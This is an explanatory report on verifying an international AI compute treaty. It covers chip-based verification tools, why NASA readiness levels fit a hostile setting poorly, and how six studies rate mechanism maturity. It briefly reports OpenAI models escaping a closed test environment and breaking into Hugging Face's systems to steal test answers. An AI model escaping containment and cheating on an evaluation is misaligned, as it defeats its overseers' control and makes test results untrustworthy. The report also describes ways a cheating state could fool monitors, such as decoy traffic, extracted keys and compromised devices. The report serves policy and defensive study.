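# Readiness levels and milestone roadmaps for verifying an international AI agreement

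## A compute treaty and the tools for checking it

A compute treaty is an agreement between states that limits AI development or use by restricting what may run on large numbers of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and operate large AI models. No such treaty exists as of early December 2026, but there are drafts. One comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, the United States and China would head a coalition of countries that limits how large training runs can be and restricts the more dangerous AI research, but leaves today's safe applications alone. Because the members would not trust one another, the proposal relies heavily on verification.

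Verification means checking that the other parties keep to the rules. A government that slows its own AI work while a rival secretly carries on may have weakened itself for nothing, so it has little reason to sign unless it can find out what the rival is doing. Researchers have proposed a fair number of verification tools, and some already give correct readings in a cooperative data centre. A treaty needs tools that give correct readings even if the inspected state, which owns the data centre, uses its money, engineers and physical possession of the hardware to falsify them. Such tools are called adversary-robust. Most of the difficulty lies in making a working tool adversary-robust.

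### Why the chips

A treaty could in principle limit training data, algorithms or electricity instead of computing power, or "compute". *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, gives five reasons for starting with compute. Compute is necessary for training a leading model, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, since outsiders can notice the space and resources that large clusters of chips take up. It is excludable, meaning that one party can keep a chip from another, which is very hard to do with a file. It is quantifiable, in operations per second, memory and connections between machines. It is also concentrated, because one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

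Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also chose to focus on chips, which have fewer other uses than electricity and are harder to hide than stored data and algorithms. Accounting for all electricity use would mean monitoring much of the economy, while a search for data and algorithms would have to be very intrusive because they take up so little room.

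Of the reasons for basing a treaty on compute, the concentration of chip manufacturing is the most likely to stop holding. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described Chinese efforts to build a home-grown "chip stack", though he thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A treaty would still be workable with a second supply chain, but verifiers could no longer count most of the world's chips by watching one manufacturer.

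A treaty that relies on counting compute would also miss AI work below a certain scale. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" use, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. That spares universities and home computers, but it also leaves out small deployments of a powerful model, which may be dangerous too. This limitation matters more every year, because faster chips and more efficient algorithms reduce the hardware needed for the same forbidden result. Baker and colleagues accept that no treaty based on compute could hold back a given capability indefinitely. Such a treaty could still keep the newest capabilities under observation long enough for states to prepare defences.

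### What a verifier has to establish

Researchers borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is being checked, and the verifier is the party checking it. The prover may be a company, or a government answering for the companies on its territory. The verifier may be a rival government or an international body. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, and the International Atomic Energy Agency acts as a third party.

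The prover first declares which large clusters it owns and what each has been used for. The verifier then has to establish that the declared work is what the prover said it was, and that there is no undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues have the verifier check for four problems, two with declared work and two with undeclared work. The prover can lie about what it ran, or truthfully declare work that breaks the rules and hope the verifier overlooks it. It can also run a secret job on a cluster the verifier knows about, or build a cluster the verifier doesn't know about.

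All four checks have to hold, because a determined cheat will target the weakest. If the chances of catching each kind of violation are p1, p2, p3 and p4, the chance of catching such a cheat is roughly the smallest, min(p1, p2, p3, p4). If a verifier would spot a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten, the cheat will build a hidden data centre, and checking declarations will do very little to catch it. The formula is approximate because a prover might split a violation, with half on a known cluster and half in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the treaty's overall limit, so that two violations just under the limit cannot add up to a large one.

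The contents of a declaration would depend on the rule. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples of claims that a prover might have to back up.

- This cluster runs inference, not training. Training is the process that produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model to generate answers. Most chips that can do one can do the other, so looking at the chips settles nothing.
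- The model running on this cluster is a particular model that has passed agreed tests. The obvious cheat is to submit a tame model for testing and run a different one afterwards.
- A training run is following the code and data that the parties agreed on.

The claim about inference is harder to verify than the claim about agreed code and data. It is a claim about what did not happen, so the verifier has to account for nearly all of the cluster's time. The claim about code and data concerns one run that the prover has declared, and the verifier can examine that run without knowing what every other machine was doing. Negotiators who want a treaty soon would benefit from considering which kind of claim they are writing.

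Secrecy complicates verification. A prover will not hand a rival its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that the verifier has secrets too, because a test of a model's biological weapons knowledge may itself contain dangerous information, and a prover who has seen the test can prepare a model to pass it.

Harack describes a way round this. While the work is running, the prover's hardware produces hash commitments, short fingerprints that reveal nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone altered it. The prover gives these to the verifier immediately. Later, the prover brings the full data to a mutually verified data centre, a facility that both sides have inspected and trust to run confidential checks. The facility checks the data against the fingerprints, runs the agreed tests, and releases only the results.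 The weakness is that a match doesn't prove the original record was true, so the verifier also needs some reason to believe that the fingerprints came from the work the chips really did.

### The families of tools

The oldest tools rely on people. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account of an earlier technical paper, lists this among the few measures that states could begin almost at once. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage also rely on people. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, which is hard to estimate in advance.

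Chip location checks address the problem of missing chips. Servers at known places send a signal to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is close by. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and a capable attacker who extracts the key can answer from a place where the chip isn't.

An on-chip mechanism is a verification function built into the AI chip or its firmware. For instance, a chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, which could keep a signed log of everything the chip does. On-chip mechanisms give the closest view of the work, but the verifier has to trust a chip that the prover, or the prover's supplier, may have designed.

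Network taps sit outside the chip and copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable, so that the verifier can compare the traffic with what the declared work should have produced. Taps are well suited to monitoring large training runs because the chips in those runs have to exchange enormous amounts of data. For the same reason, a treaty could make large runs impractical by capping the bandwidth between chips.

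Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power draw. If verifiers can observe sample workloads first, they can learn which patterns go with harmless use. They can also compare measured electricity use with what the declared jobs should have consumed. If the measured use is far higher, something else was running.

Recomputation means rerunning a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the results match. It can catch false declarations but not undeclared work, so Baker and colleagues pair it with analog sensors in a single layer of verification.

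Secure enclosures are casings around a chip or board that reveal tampering or respond to it, for example by erasing keys. They protect the other devices, which must stay for years in a building that the prover controls, but they don't verify anything about AI themselves.

Some of these tools work with chips that states already own. Taps, sensors and enclosures can all be retrofitted to existing data centres and chips. Recomputation requires no changes to the prover's chips but needs a separate trusted cluster. Recent Nvidia chips already include one on-chip mechanism, confidential computing, which lets an approved program process data without exposing them to the machine's owner. But Nvidia built it for commercial customers, and Harack thinks it would be foolhardy to rely on it against the United States or China. Stronger on-chip mechanisms would require new chips, which the UN Scientific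 Advisory Board expects would take a few years to design and install in enough of the world's data centres.

Retrofits are quicker to put in place but reveal less. A power meter can show that a chip was busy, but not what it was computing. The distinction between the two groups is also less clear for the strongest network taps, which Baker and colleagues expect would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. A treaty signed in the near future would therefore have to begin with people, records and retrofits, and add better chips later if they become available.

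### The nine readiness levels

Engineers have a standard way of saying how far along a technology is. The technology readiness level, or TRL, is a score from 1 to 9, and it comes from the American space programme. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, the NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the first version in 1974 with seven levels. NASA did not formally define them until 1989, and it moved to nine in the 1990s. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, set out the nine, which in plainer words are these:

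1. Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles.
2. Someone has worked out a possible use, which is still speculative.
3. Analysis and laboratory experiments show that the crucial part of the idea works.
4. The basic components work together in a laboratory, perhaps as a rough assembly on a bench.
5. The components work together in a "relevant environment", meaning a simulated or fairly realistic version of the conditions they will face.
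6. A prototype of the system works in a relevant environment.
7. A prototype at or near full size works in the real operating environment, which for NASA is space.
8. The finished system has passed its tests.
9. The system has done its job on real missions.

NASA uses the fuel cell as an example. When people know that hydrogen and oxygen can combine to produce electricity, and somebody suggests building a machine to do it, the technology is at level 1. The fuel cells that powered the space shuttle were at level 9. If an engineer then proposed a major improvement, the new design would start at level 1, while the old one would stay at level 9. This is a problem for AI verification, because a tap proven on one generation of chips does not keep its level if engineers have to redesign it for the next.

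Technologies usually move up the readiness levels slowly. According to NASA's account, a noise-reducing jet nozzle took about seven years to go from concept to commercial aircraft, a pace that one of the agency's managers called "almost meteoric".

The scale has since spread well beyond spacecraft. *Appendix VIII*, from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes it as the most common way of communicating how ready a new technology is, and agencies including the Defense Department use it. It is a natural choice for assessing whether a treaty could be verified, but it was developed for equipment that had to survive harsh conditions in space, not deliberate attempts to make it fail.

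### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country can realistically slow down alone.

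An early version carried 1,171 names, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison was citing 1,324. Senior signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment.

*More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the workers want the option of slowing down later. They did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they do not want one. The timing was partly due to OpenAI's disclosure earlier that month that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

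The signatories' most relevant claim for verification is that the world "lacks" the tools for pacing AI progress. Other assessments of readiness are less categorical. Amodo's engineers responded to the statement by describing pilot systems already under construction and arguing that verifying rules on AI development is possible. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, wrote more cautiously in November that the mechanisms "vary in maturity". The statement names no mechanism and does not mention chips. Groups such as Amodo, who have tools to offer, make the link from pacing AI to checking chips.

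Governments have moved more slowly. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

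When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that a human should always be involved in major military action. Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these understandings limits what either country may run on its chips. The chips themselves remain in dispute, with new friction over American export restrictions in the days around the meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs among the unresolved issues.

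## Why technology readiness levels fit a hostile setting poorly

The argument that NASA's readiness scale copes badly with a compute treaty, where the device has to work inside a rival's building, has five premises:

1. A readiness level records performance in an expected environment, but a treaty's environment includes an opponent who studies the device and adapts.
2. A device's real readiness can therefore fall when somebody finds a new attack, even though the device hasn't changed.
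3. A verification system has many parts, and the opponent chooses which one to attack.
4. Both sides have to trust the same device, although each suspects the other of tampering with it.
5. How much certainty is enough is partly a political judgement, which no test can settle.

Each of these premises is hard to dispute on its own. The disagreement is over how much they weaken the case for using the scale, since a careful assessor can already allow for some of them, and the scale has uses that a replacement would have to match.

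### A network tap in a rival's data centre

Companies have long used network taps to watch their own traffic, so as a telecom product, a tap belongs at level 9. A treaty body might buy the same model and fit it to the cables between AI chips in a rival's data centre.

A company monitoring its own network wants an accurate copy of the traffic, so the manufacturer of a network tap had no reason to test whether the tap's owner could defeat it. A prover who is cheating on the agreement can use the same tap but send the secret work over an untapped cable, feed decoy traffic through the tapped one, or alter the tap's software after the inspectors leave. An honest prover would worry that a device that copies everything passing between AI chips could carry the model weights out of the building, which the manufacturer had no reason to test for either.

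Under NASA's own rules, the tap would lose its level 9 rating. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) explains that a component holds level 9 only if it has worked in an identical configuration in an identical environment. NASA's flowchart drops a proven unit to level 5 even if only its configuration has changed. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) likewise tells assessors to re-evaluate an existing technology if a programme depends on using it in a new way.

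The tap may be at level 9 in a building with a cooperative host, but it should be rated level 4 where the host may cheat. Level 5 requires a test in a relevant environment, which here includes a host who cheats. Until somebody has tested the tap against such a host, it has only passed bench tests for this use.

So far the scale has given a sensible result, at least when an assessor applies it strictly. It is less useful when engineers try to raise the tap's level again. Engineers can specify a satellite's environment by temperature, vibration and radiation, but the nine levels don't specify an opponent's budget, how many months it has, or whether to assume it has seen the design.

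Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at NASA and six companies and found a milder version of this problem in ordinary engineering. The definitions don't specify whether a test should reproduce normal operation or the worst case. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier described reviews in which one person asks for a specific test and another thinks a simulation is enough. An aircraft maker can probably settle that in a meeting, but a treaty instrument has to survive the worst case, and the host's engineers decide what that is.

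### An opponent who learns

When a valve has worked on a thousand dives, the next dive will probably be much like the earlier ones, so the record is good evidence. Tests of this kind estimate how often a device works on average, across the conditions it will meet. A verifier needs to know how the device performs under the best attack that the prover can afford. If A is the set of affordable attacks, the figure that matters is

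r = min over all a in A of P(correct reading | attack a).

New techniques and cheaper equipment add attacks to A. Because r is the minimum over A, it can only stay level or fall until engineers change the device. Years of service count in favour of a spacecraft component, but a tap's years of service also give an opponent time to study it.

A tap's service record is harder to interpret than a thruster's. Mission control finds out when a thruster fails, but a tap that an opponent has fooled gives the same reading as it would if the host were complying. Level 9 requires success on real missions, and a verifier may have no way of knowing whether the tap has had any successes.

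Confidence in a technology can fall after it goes on sale, as it did with secure enclaves, the protected areas of a processor designed to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. Intel's version, SGX, was a commercial product and would have scored very high for maturity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts the series of attacks that followed, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, as a warning about how hard it is to make enclaves secure in practice. A buyer could not have predicted these attacks from SGX's readiness level.

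Physical attacks are also getting cheaper. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that prices are falling for scanning electron microscopes, which can reveal a chip's design, and for focused ion beams, which can alter a finished chip. The methods that manufacturers use to diagnose faulty chips also help attackers. Smaller features and more complicated packaging do make it harder for an attacker to find a particular circuit, but they also make it harder for a defender to find a malicious circuit hidden in the chip.

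### The part that the opponent chooses

Readiness levels apply to single components, so a project manager with hundreds of scores needs a way to combine them. A popular method is the "weakest link", which gives the whole system the score of its lowest component. An engineering manager at BP, the oil company, made a reasonable complaint about this method to Olechowski and colleagues. New outlet valves that nobody had tested under the sea could lower the score of an entire blowout preventer, the device that seals an out-of-control well, to level 3. This would alarm management, even though a pressure-chamber test would quickly raise the valves to level 5.

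The rule is too pessimistic for a blowout preventer, because nobody is searching for an untested valve to exploit. A treaty verification system faces an opponent who is searching, and who may need to find very little. For example, one proposed tool would cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes how an attacker who compromised a small number of devices could use them to pass averaged training updates between clusters that the treaty requires to be separate. This would defeat the cap even if thousands of other devices worked as intended.

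The weakest point in a system may be an interface, where components meet, and readiness levels do not score interfaces. A technology manager at BP with 18 years in the industry blamed many of the big mistakes on poorly managed interfaces. Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) later surveyed people who use the scale and found that problems of system complexity, a group that includes integration and interfaces, mattered most to respondents. In a verification system, an attacker would look early at interfaces such as the link from the tap to the computer that stores its records, and the route those records take to the inspectors.

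The weakest-link rule can also be too harsh on a verification system. It suits parts that must all work, such as a tap and the key that signs its records, but not separate checks that an opponent has to defeat together. Two independent checks that each catch a violation 70% of the time will together catch 91%, because 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. If a single stolen key defeats both, the figure drops to zero. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes well-resourced states working hard to get round the checks, and still holds that individually incomplete mechanisms could add up to an effective regime. Whether they do depends on how many checks one attack can defeat, which component scores don't measure.

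### Trusting the same device

The problem of joint trust arose in nuclear arms control with radiation detectors. High-purity germanium detectors, which identify materials by their gamma rays, are standard laboratory instruments, but a detailed reading from a warhead can reveal its design. Padilla and Valencia's *Arms Control Verification Technologies*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, lists the need to protect such information among the difficulties that warhead inspections involve beyond those of ordinary nuclear safeguards.

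One answer is to have electronics turn the detailed reading into a pass or fail, such as a green or red light. This better protects the host's secrets, but the verifier can't tell whether a green light is a real result or somebody has wired it to stay green. Specialists distinguish between certification, which satisfies the host that the equipment is safe and reveals no secrets, and authentication, which satisfies the verifier that the equipment is genuine and its results are true.

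The two tasks interfere with each other. If the verifier has the device alone just before the measurement, the host will wonder whether it now contains a transmitter, and if the host has it, the verifier will wonder whether the light can be trusted. The detectors were mature while joint authentication was still a research problem, and a readiness level for the detector alone would not have shown this. The field still uses the ordinary scale, and the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) includes a standard readiness table as an appendix.

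AI chips have a similar problem. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) observes that anyone relying on today's secure enclaves has to trust the manufacturer, and has to trust the people with physical access not to attack. If an American chip were installed in a Chinese data centre under a treaty between the two countries, China would have reason to doubt the manufacturer, and the United States would have reason to doubt the people with physical access.

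Ansari considers tampering during manufacture the more serious threat from a state. Opening and editing chips one at a time doesn't scale to thousands, whereas a backdoor inserted during design or in the factory spreads through a whole production run. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available countermeasures and finds that no single technique gives enough protection.

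Readiness for a treaty therefore depends on which party is judging it. A tap that American laboratories have examined for years may be ready for the United States, but it isn't ready for China if Chinese engineers have never taken one apart. The treaty can rely on the tap only when both countries are satisfied.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to conduct on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, but the Americans asked for seven.

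Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also created opportunities for espionage. Besides the numbers, the two sides still differed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The negotiations did not produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive verification.

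A seismograph with a perfect readiness score would not have resolved this. One that could identify more tremors might have helped, because fewer ambiguous readings would have led to fewer requests to visit. But some readings would have remained ambiguous, and somebody would still have had to decide how much ambiguity to tolerate.

The same decision affects how secure an AI chip has to be. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discusses "tamper-evident" chips, which don't stop an attacker but keep permanent marks of the attempt. The report says these could be secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Without inspections, a chip would need something closer to full tamper-proofing. What negotiators agree about access can therefore change whether a chip is ready, even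 if its laboratory results stay the same.

Daley adds that stronger assurance tends to expose more valuable information, so progress on one verification problem can make another worse. A single rising scale can't represent this tradeoff. For example, doubling a sensor's precision could earn it a better score but make the host unwilling to have it on site.

### Other scales

Security engineers have their own rating scales for equipment, such as FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which hold keys and encrypt data. Roughly, level 2 of its four levels requires that tampering leave evidence, level 3 adds a response such as erasing the keys when somebody opens the cover, and level 4 requires protection against intrusion from any direction and against abnormal voltages and temperatures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests regular audits against similar standards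 for AI hardware. These would be useful, but a certificate would cover the module and not whether the data fed into it is genuine, so a tap in a level 4 casing could still produce a secure fingerprint of decoy traffic.

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, rates an attack by adding up points for the time it takes, the expertise it requires, the attackers' knowledge of the product, the access they need and their equipment. The total is the "attack potential", which runs from basic to high. This is much closer to what a treaty needs, because it describes the opponent in terms that two parties could argue about. But the top level is too low, because a state could easily spend more than six months on an attack. In the general scoring table, an attack that needs more than six months and several kinds of expert scores 27 points from those two factors alone,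 and the highest rating requires resistance only to attacks scoring up to 24.

System readiness levels try to correct the focus on single components by combining ordinary readiness levels with scores for the interfaces between components into one figure between 0 and 1. Critics have objected to the averaging and to the assumption that the two kinds of score are independent. Practitioners have had little success with the method. Engineers at John Deere, the tractor maker, told Olechowski and colleagues that they had tried it and "the math didn't work". Averages are also a poor choice in a hostile setting, because an opponent will target the weakest component. If nine components are at level 9 and one is at level 1, the average is still 8.2.

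In *A Technology Assessment Methodology for Arms Control*, Laurie, Schofield and others at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment worked with Swedish colleagues to assess germanium detectors and two other techniques. They judged how well each would do particular jobs in a verified dismantling of warheads, rather than rating it on a general scale. They assumed a well-engineered version of each technique instead of whatever was on the market. This method shows where a technology would run into trouble under a given treaty, but not how much engineering remains, which is the main purpose of a readiness level.

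The most useful alternative for AI chips may be the CNAS classification, which sorts the settings in which a chip has to work by the behaviour of the people trying to defeat it:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught.
- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care who finds out.

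CNAS warns that commercial versions of on-chip security generally don't defend against a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends further research on sorting verification tools by whether they can withstand such an attacker.

Ansari instead sorts attackers into companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states with specialised laboratories. This is a better guide to which attacks are possible, but the CNAS classification is more useful for deciding which defences are worthwhile because it includes the fear of discovery. Tamper evidence can deter a state in the covert setting, which wants to cheat on a treaty while staying in it. It cannot deter a state that no longer minds being caught, although the other side can still learn from it that the treaty is failing. Ansari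 uses an analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency to reach much the same standard for states, that an attack should leave traces for somebody to find later.

The CNAS classification is incomplete too, because it describes the setting and not the tool. It can't be used to judge whether a particular tap has been built or would survive. The setting can also change while the tap is in place. For example, a government preparing to leave a treaty might cheat covertly for a year and then openly for a month.

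### What the scale is still good for

The case for readiness levels is mostly practical. Engineers, managers and funders in different fields already understand them, and they make it harder to present a design on paper as a finished product. GAO says assessments can protect programme managers from accepting immature technology, whether unknowingly or under pressure.

There is some evidence that the maturity of a programme's technologies at the start of development matters. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. The others had average development cost growth of 32% and an average delay of 20 months. GAO's examples include the Comanche helicopter, which began with technologies at levels 3 and 5. Its costs grew by 101%, though GAO notes that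 changes of scope and funding also contributed.

These are correlations, and easier projects probably start with more mature technology. Another study that Olechowski and colleagues mention found no significant correlation between conducting formal readiness assessments and how well programmes turned out. Immature technology does seem to be a bad sign, but there is less evidence that scoring it helps. GAO itself claims only that a readiness assessment identifies concerns that a proper risk assessment should take up, not that it measures a project's risk.

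The best argument for using readiness levels in a compute treaty is that many verification tools don't yet work even when the host cooperates. There is little sense in paying experts to attack a device that fails ordinary lab tests. A funder with ten proposals can use the levels to see which exist only on paper and what each needs to demonstrate next. But a high score is not enough reason to rely on a tool.

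### Adding a second score

An obvious fix is to keep the readiness level and add a score for adversarial testing. Ansari partly does this for classifiers that detect AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. These classifiers have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them on work that an operator has disguised. Ansari therefore rates them as deployable now (levels 7 to 9) in cooperative data centres, but as near-term (levels 4 to 6) where operators try to evade them.

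This is better than a single 8, but the lower rating is an estimate of how much engineering remains, and no attack has tested it. A real second score would have to come from people trying to defeat the tool. To be meaningful, it would have to be reported with the version they attacked, the date, their budget and time, whether they had seen the design, and what they achieved. The tap in the rival's data centre might then be rated "level 9, untested", and a minister would not mistake it for a finished treaty instrument.

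A dated score of this kind can fall when someone discovers a new attack, while the readiness level stays the same. If the testers attack the whole installation, the score also covers the interfaces and any key that several checks share. The score therefore accounts reasonably well for an adaptive opponent and for weak parts. CNAS has proposed a compatible approach in which governments would rely on chip mechanisms in progressively harder settings as testing continued, perhaps starting with a public prize for finding security flaws in today's chips.

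Getting both governments to trust the result is harder. Each would want its own experts to carry out the attack, but experts who work for a future prover have a reason to hide their best discovery, so their score would reflect only what they were willing to reveal. Independent testers would have less reason to hold back, but both governments would have to accept them and let them see equipment whose details one side might prefer to keep secret.

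A second score would also leave open what score is high enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sensibly warns against letting the perfect be the enemy of the good, but two governments may disagree about what is good enough. A tap that an opponent would need fifty million dollars and a year to defeat might satisfy a government that expects a year's warning to be plenty, but it would not satisfy one that expects the AI race to be over by then.

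## Expert assessments of which mechanisms are ready

Nobody has used verification mechanisms to enforce a compute treaty, so governments have to rely largely on researchers' opinions about which are ready. At least six studies published between August 2024 and April 2026 rate these mechanisms. Their authors mostly agree that inspectors and whistleblower programmes could begin work soon, and that mechanisms needing new security features in AI chips could not. Only one of the six studies uses technology readiness levels, and none of the authors tried to defeat a working device before rating it.

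### Six studies and their scales

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two need special hardware that reports a chip's location or signals its misuse. Wasil and colleagues compiled the list from the literature on AI and arms control and from informal interviews, and they describe it as an initial step, not a systematic review.

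Wasil and colleagues then estimated whether each method needs little, some or significant further research. Much of their reasoning relies on precedents such as New START, which let the United States and Russia carry out 18 inspections a year. Precedent is a decent reason to think a method is practicable, but a weaker one to think it would catch a hidden training run. They also suggest a way to evade each method, such as putting a data centre inside a power plant or pumping its heat into a large body of water, but they don't mention these evasions when explaining their research estimates.

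*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, came out three months later and rates the feasibility of dozens of separate "building blocks". They reviewed the literature and talked to experts. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means some innovation is needed, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means the project is very difficult or politically intractable.

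In these ratings, Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. They also rate how hard a mechanism would be to build, not whether anyone has built it, so they can rate many mechanisms High while warning that the vast majority of their approaches are not ready. They have low confidence in most of the ratings and call them quick, preliminary estimates.

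In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) also used Low, Medium and High, but to grade "technological readiness". Low means that a measure has no functional prototype and that important aspects are still undefined. Of their 35 measures, 15 are High, 12 are Medium and 8 are Low. Periodic data centre inspections and tracking chip shipments are High, while inspections of chip factories are Medium. All three measures that depend on governance features in the chip hardware are Low. These ratings are also the authors' preliminary best estimates.

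Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and considered each mechanism's effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, set-up speed and cost, but did not grade the mechanisms. They also conducted 18 semi-structured interviews with specialists in fields such as hardware, computer security and international relations. They asked the interviewees to point out errors and omissions or to answer narrower technical questions, not to vote on which mechanisms were ready.

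Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could in principle handle every verification task, from checking declarations to finding hidden clusters. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and analog sensors combined with recomputation. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could circumvent the technical layers until substantially more research is done. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation.

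In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. She judged them on technical, institutional and political feasibility, and on whether anyone could introduce them within about a year. Of the three she discusses in detail, she rates a public database of news, patents, shipping records and company announcements High, because researchers could build one without permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI developers Medium, and compulsory hardware inventories Low because no organisation has the power to demand them.

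The explicit readiness levels come from Ansari, who reviewed literature from 2022 to 2026 and sorted 20 mechanisms into four bands by technology readiness level (TRL). "Currently deployable" is TRL 7 to 9, "near-term" is 4 to 6, "requires R&D" is 2 to 3, and "speculative" is 1. When sources disagreed, Ansari took the more conservative view.

These bands are less precise than they look. The near-term band covers everything from a rough assembly on a bench to a prototype tested in realistic conditions. The top band includes anything with a functional prototype, although NASA's level 7 requires that prototype to work in the real operating environment. Ansari also relies partly on other people's verbal grades, citing Barnett and colleagues' Low rating for on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations, and citing them again, along with Wasil and colleagues, for inspections.

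### The ratings side by side

The table keeps each study's own terms, so "High" means something different in each column. All the readiness levels are Ansari's. For Wasil and colleagues, the table mostly gives the reason behind the estimate, and for Baker and colleagues, it summarises their verdict. A dash means the study gives no comparable rating.

| Mechanism | Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Barnett and colleagues, 2025 | Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Krawec, 2026 | Ansari, 2026 | Missing capability |
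|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre inspections | Some research needed | High | High | — | — | TRL 7–9 | Wasil and colleagues: standards for inspectors to apply |
| Whistleblowers | Precedents exist | High | High | Ready to implement, effectiveness unclear | — | — | Baker and colleagues: a way to know how many insiders would stay loyal |
| Chip registry or hardware inventory | — | High | High, for tracking shipments | — | Low | TRL 4–6 | Krawec: a central body that can demand declarations |
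| Public database of open sources | — | — | — | Less robust supplement | High | — | Krawec: complete coverage |
| Chip location tracking | Hardware needs research | High, for timed replies | Low | — | — | TRL 4–6 in software, 2–3 in hardware | Scher and Thiergart: keys that a state cannot extract |
| On-chip reporting or metering | Hardware and firmware need research | Medium | Low | Severe security problems | — | TRL 2–3 | Baker and colleagues: heavily vetted security features in leading chips |
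| Network taps and guard processors | — | Medium | Low | Could be retrofitted, but technical and security problems remain | — | TRL 2–3 | Baker and colleagues: proof that a cluster ran only the declared work |
| Power monitoring | Exists, but little work on AI training | Medium | High, within data centre monitoring | Unsolved technical problems | — | TRL 7–9 if coarse, 4–6 if specific to AI | Baker and colleagues: a model of the power that declared work should use |
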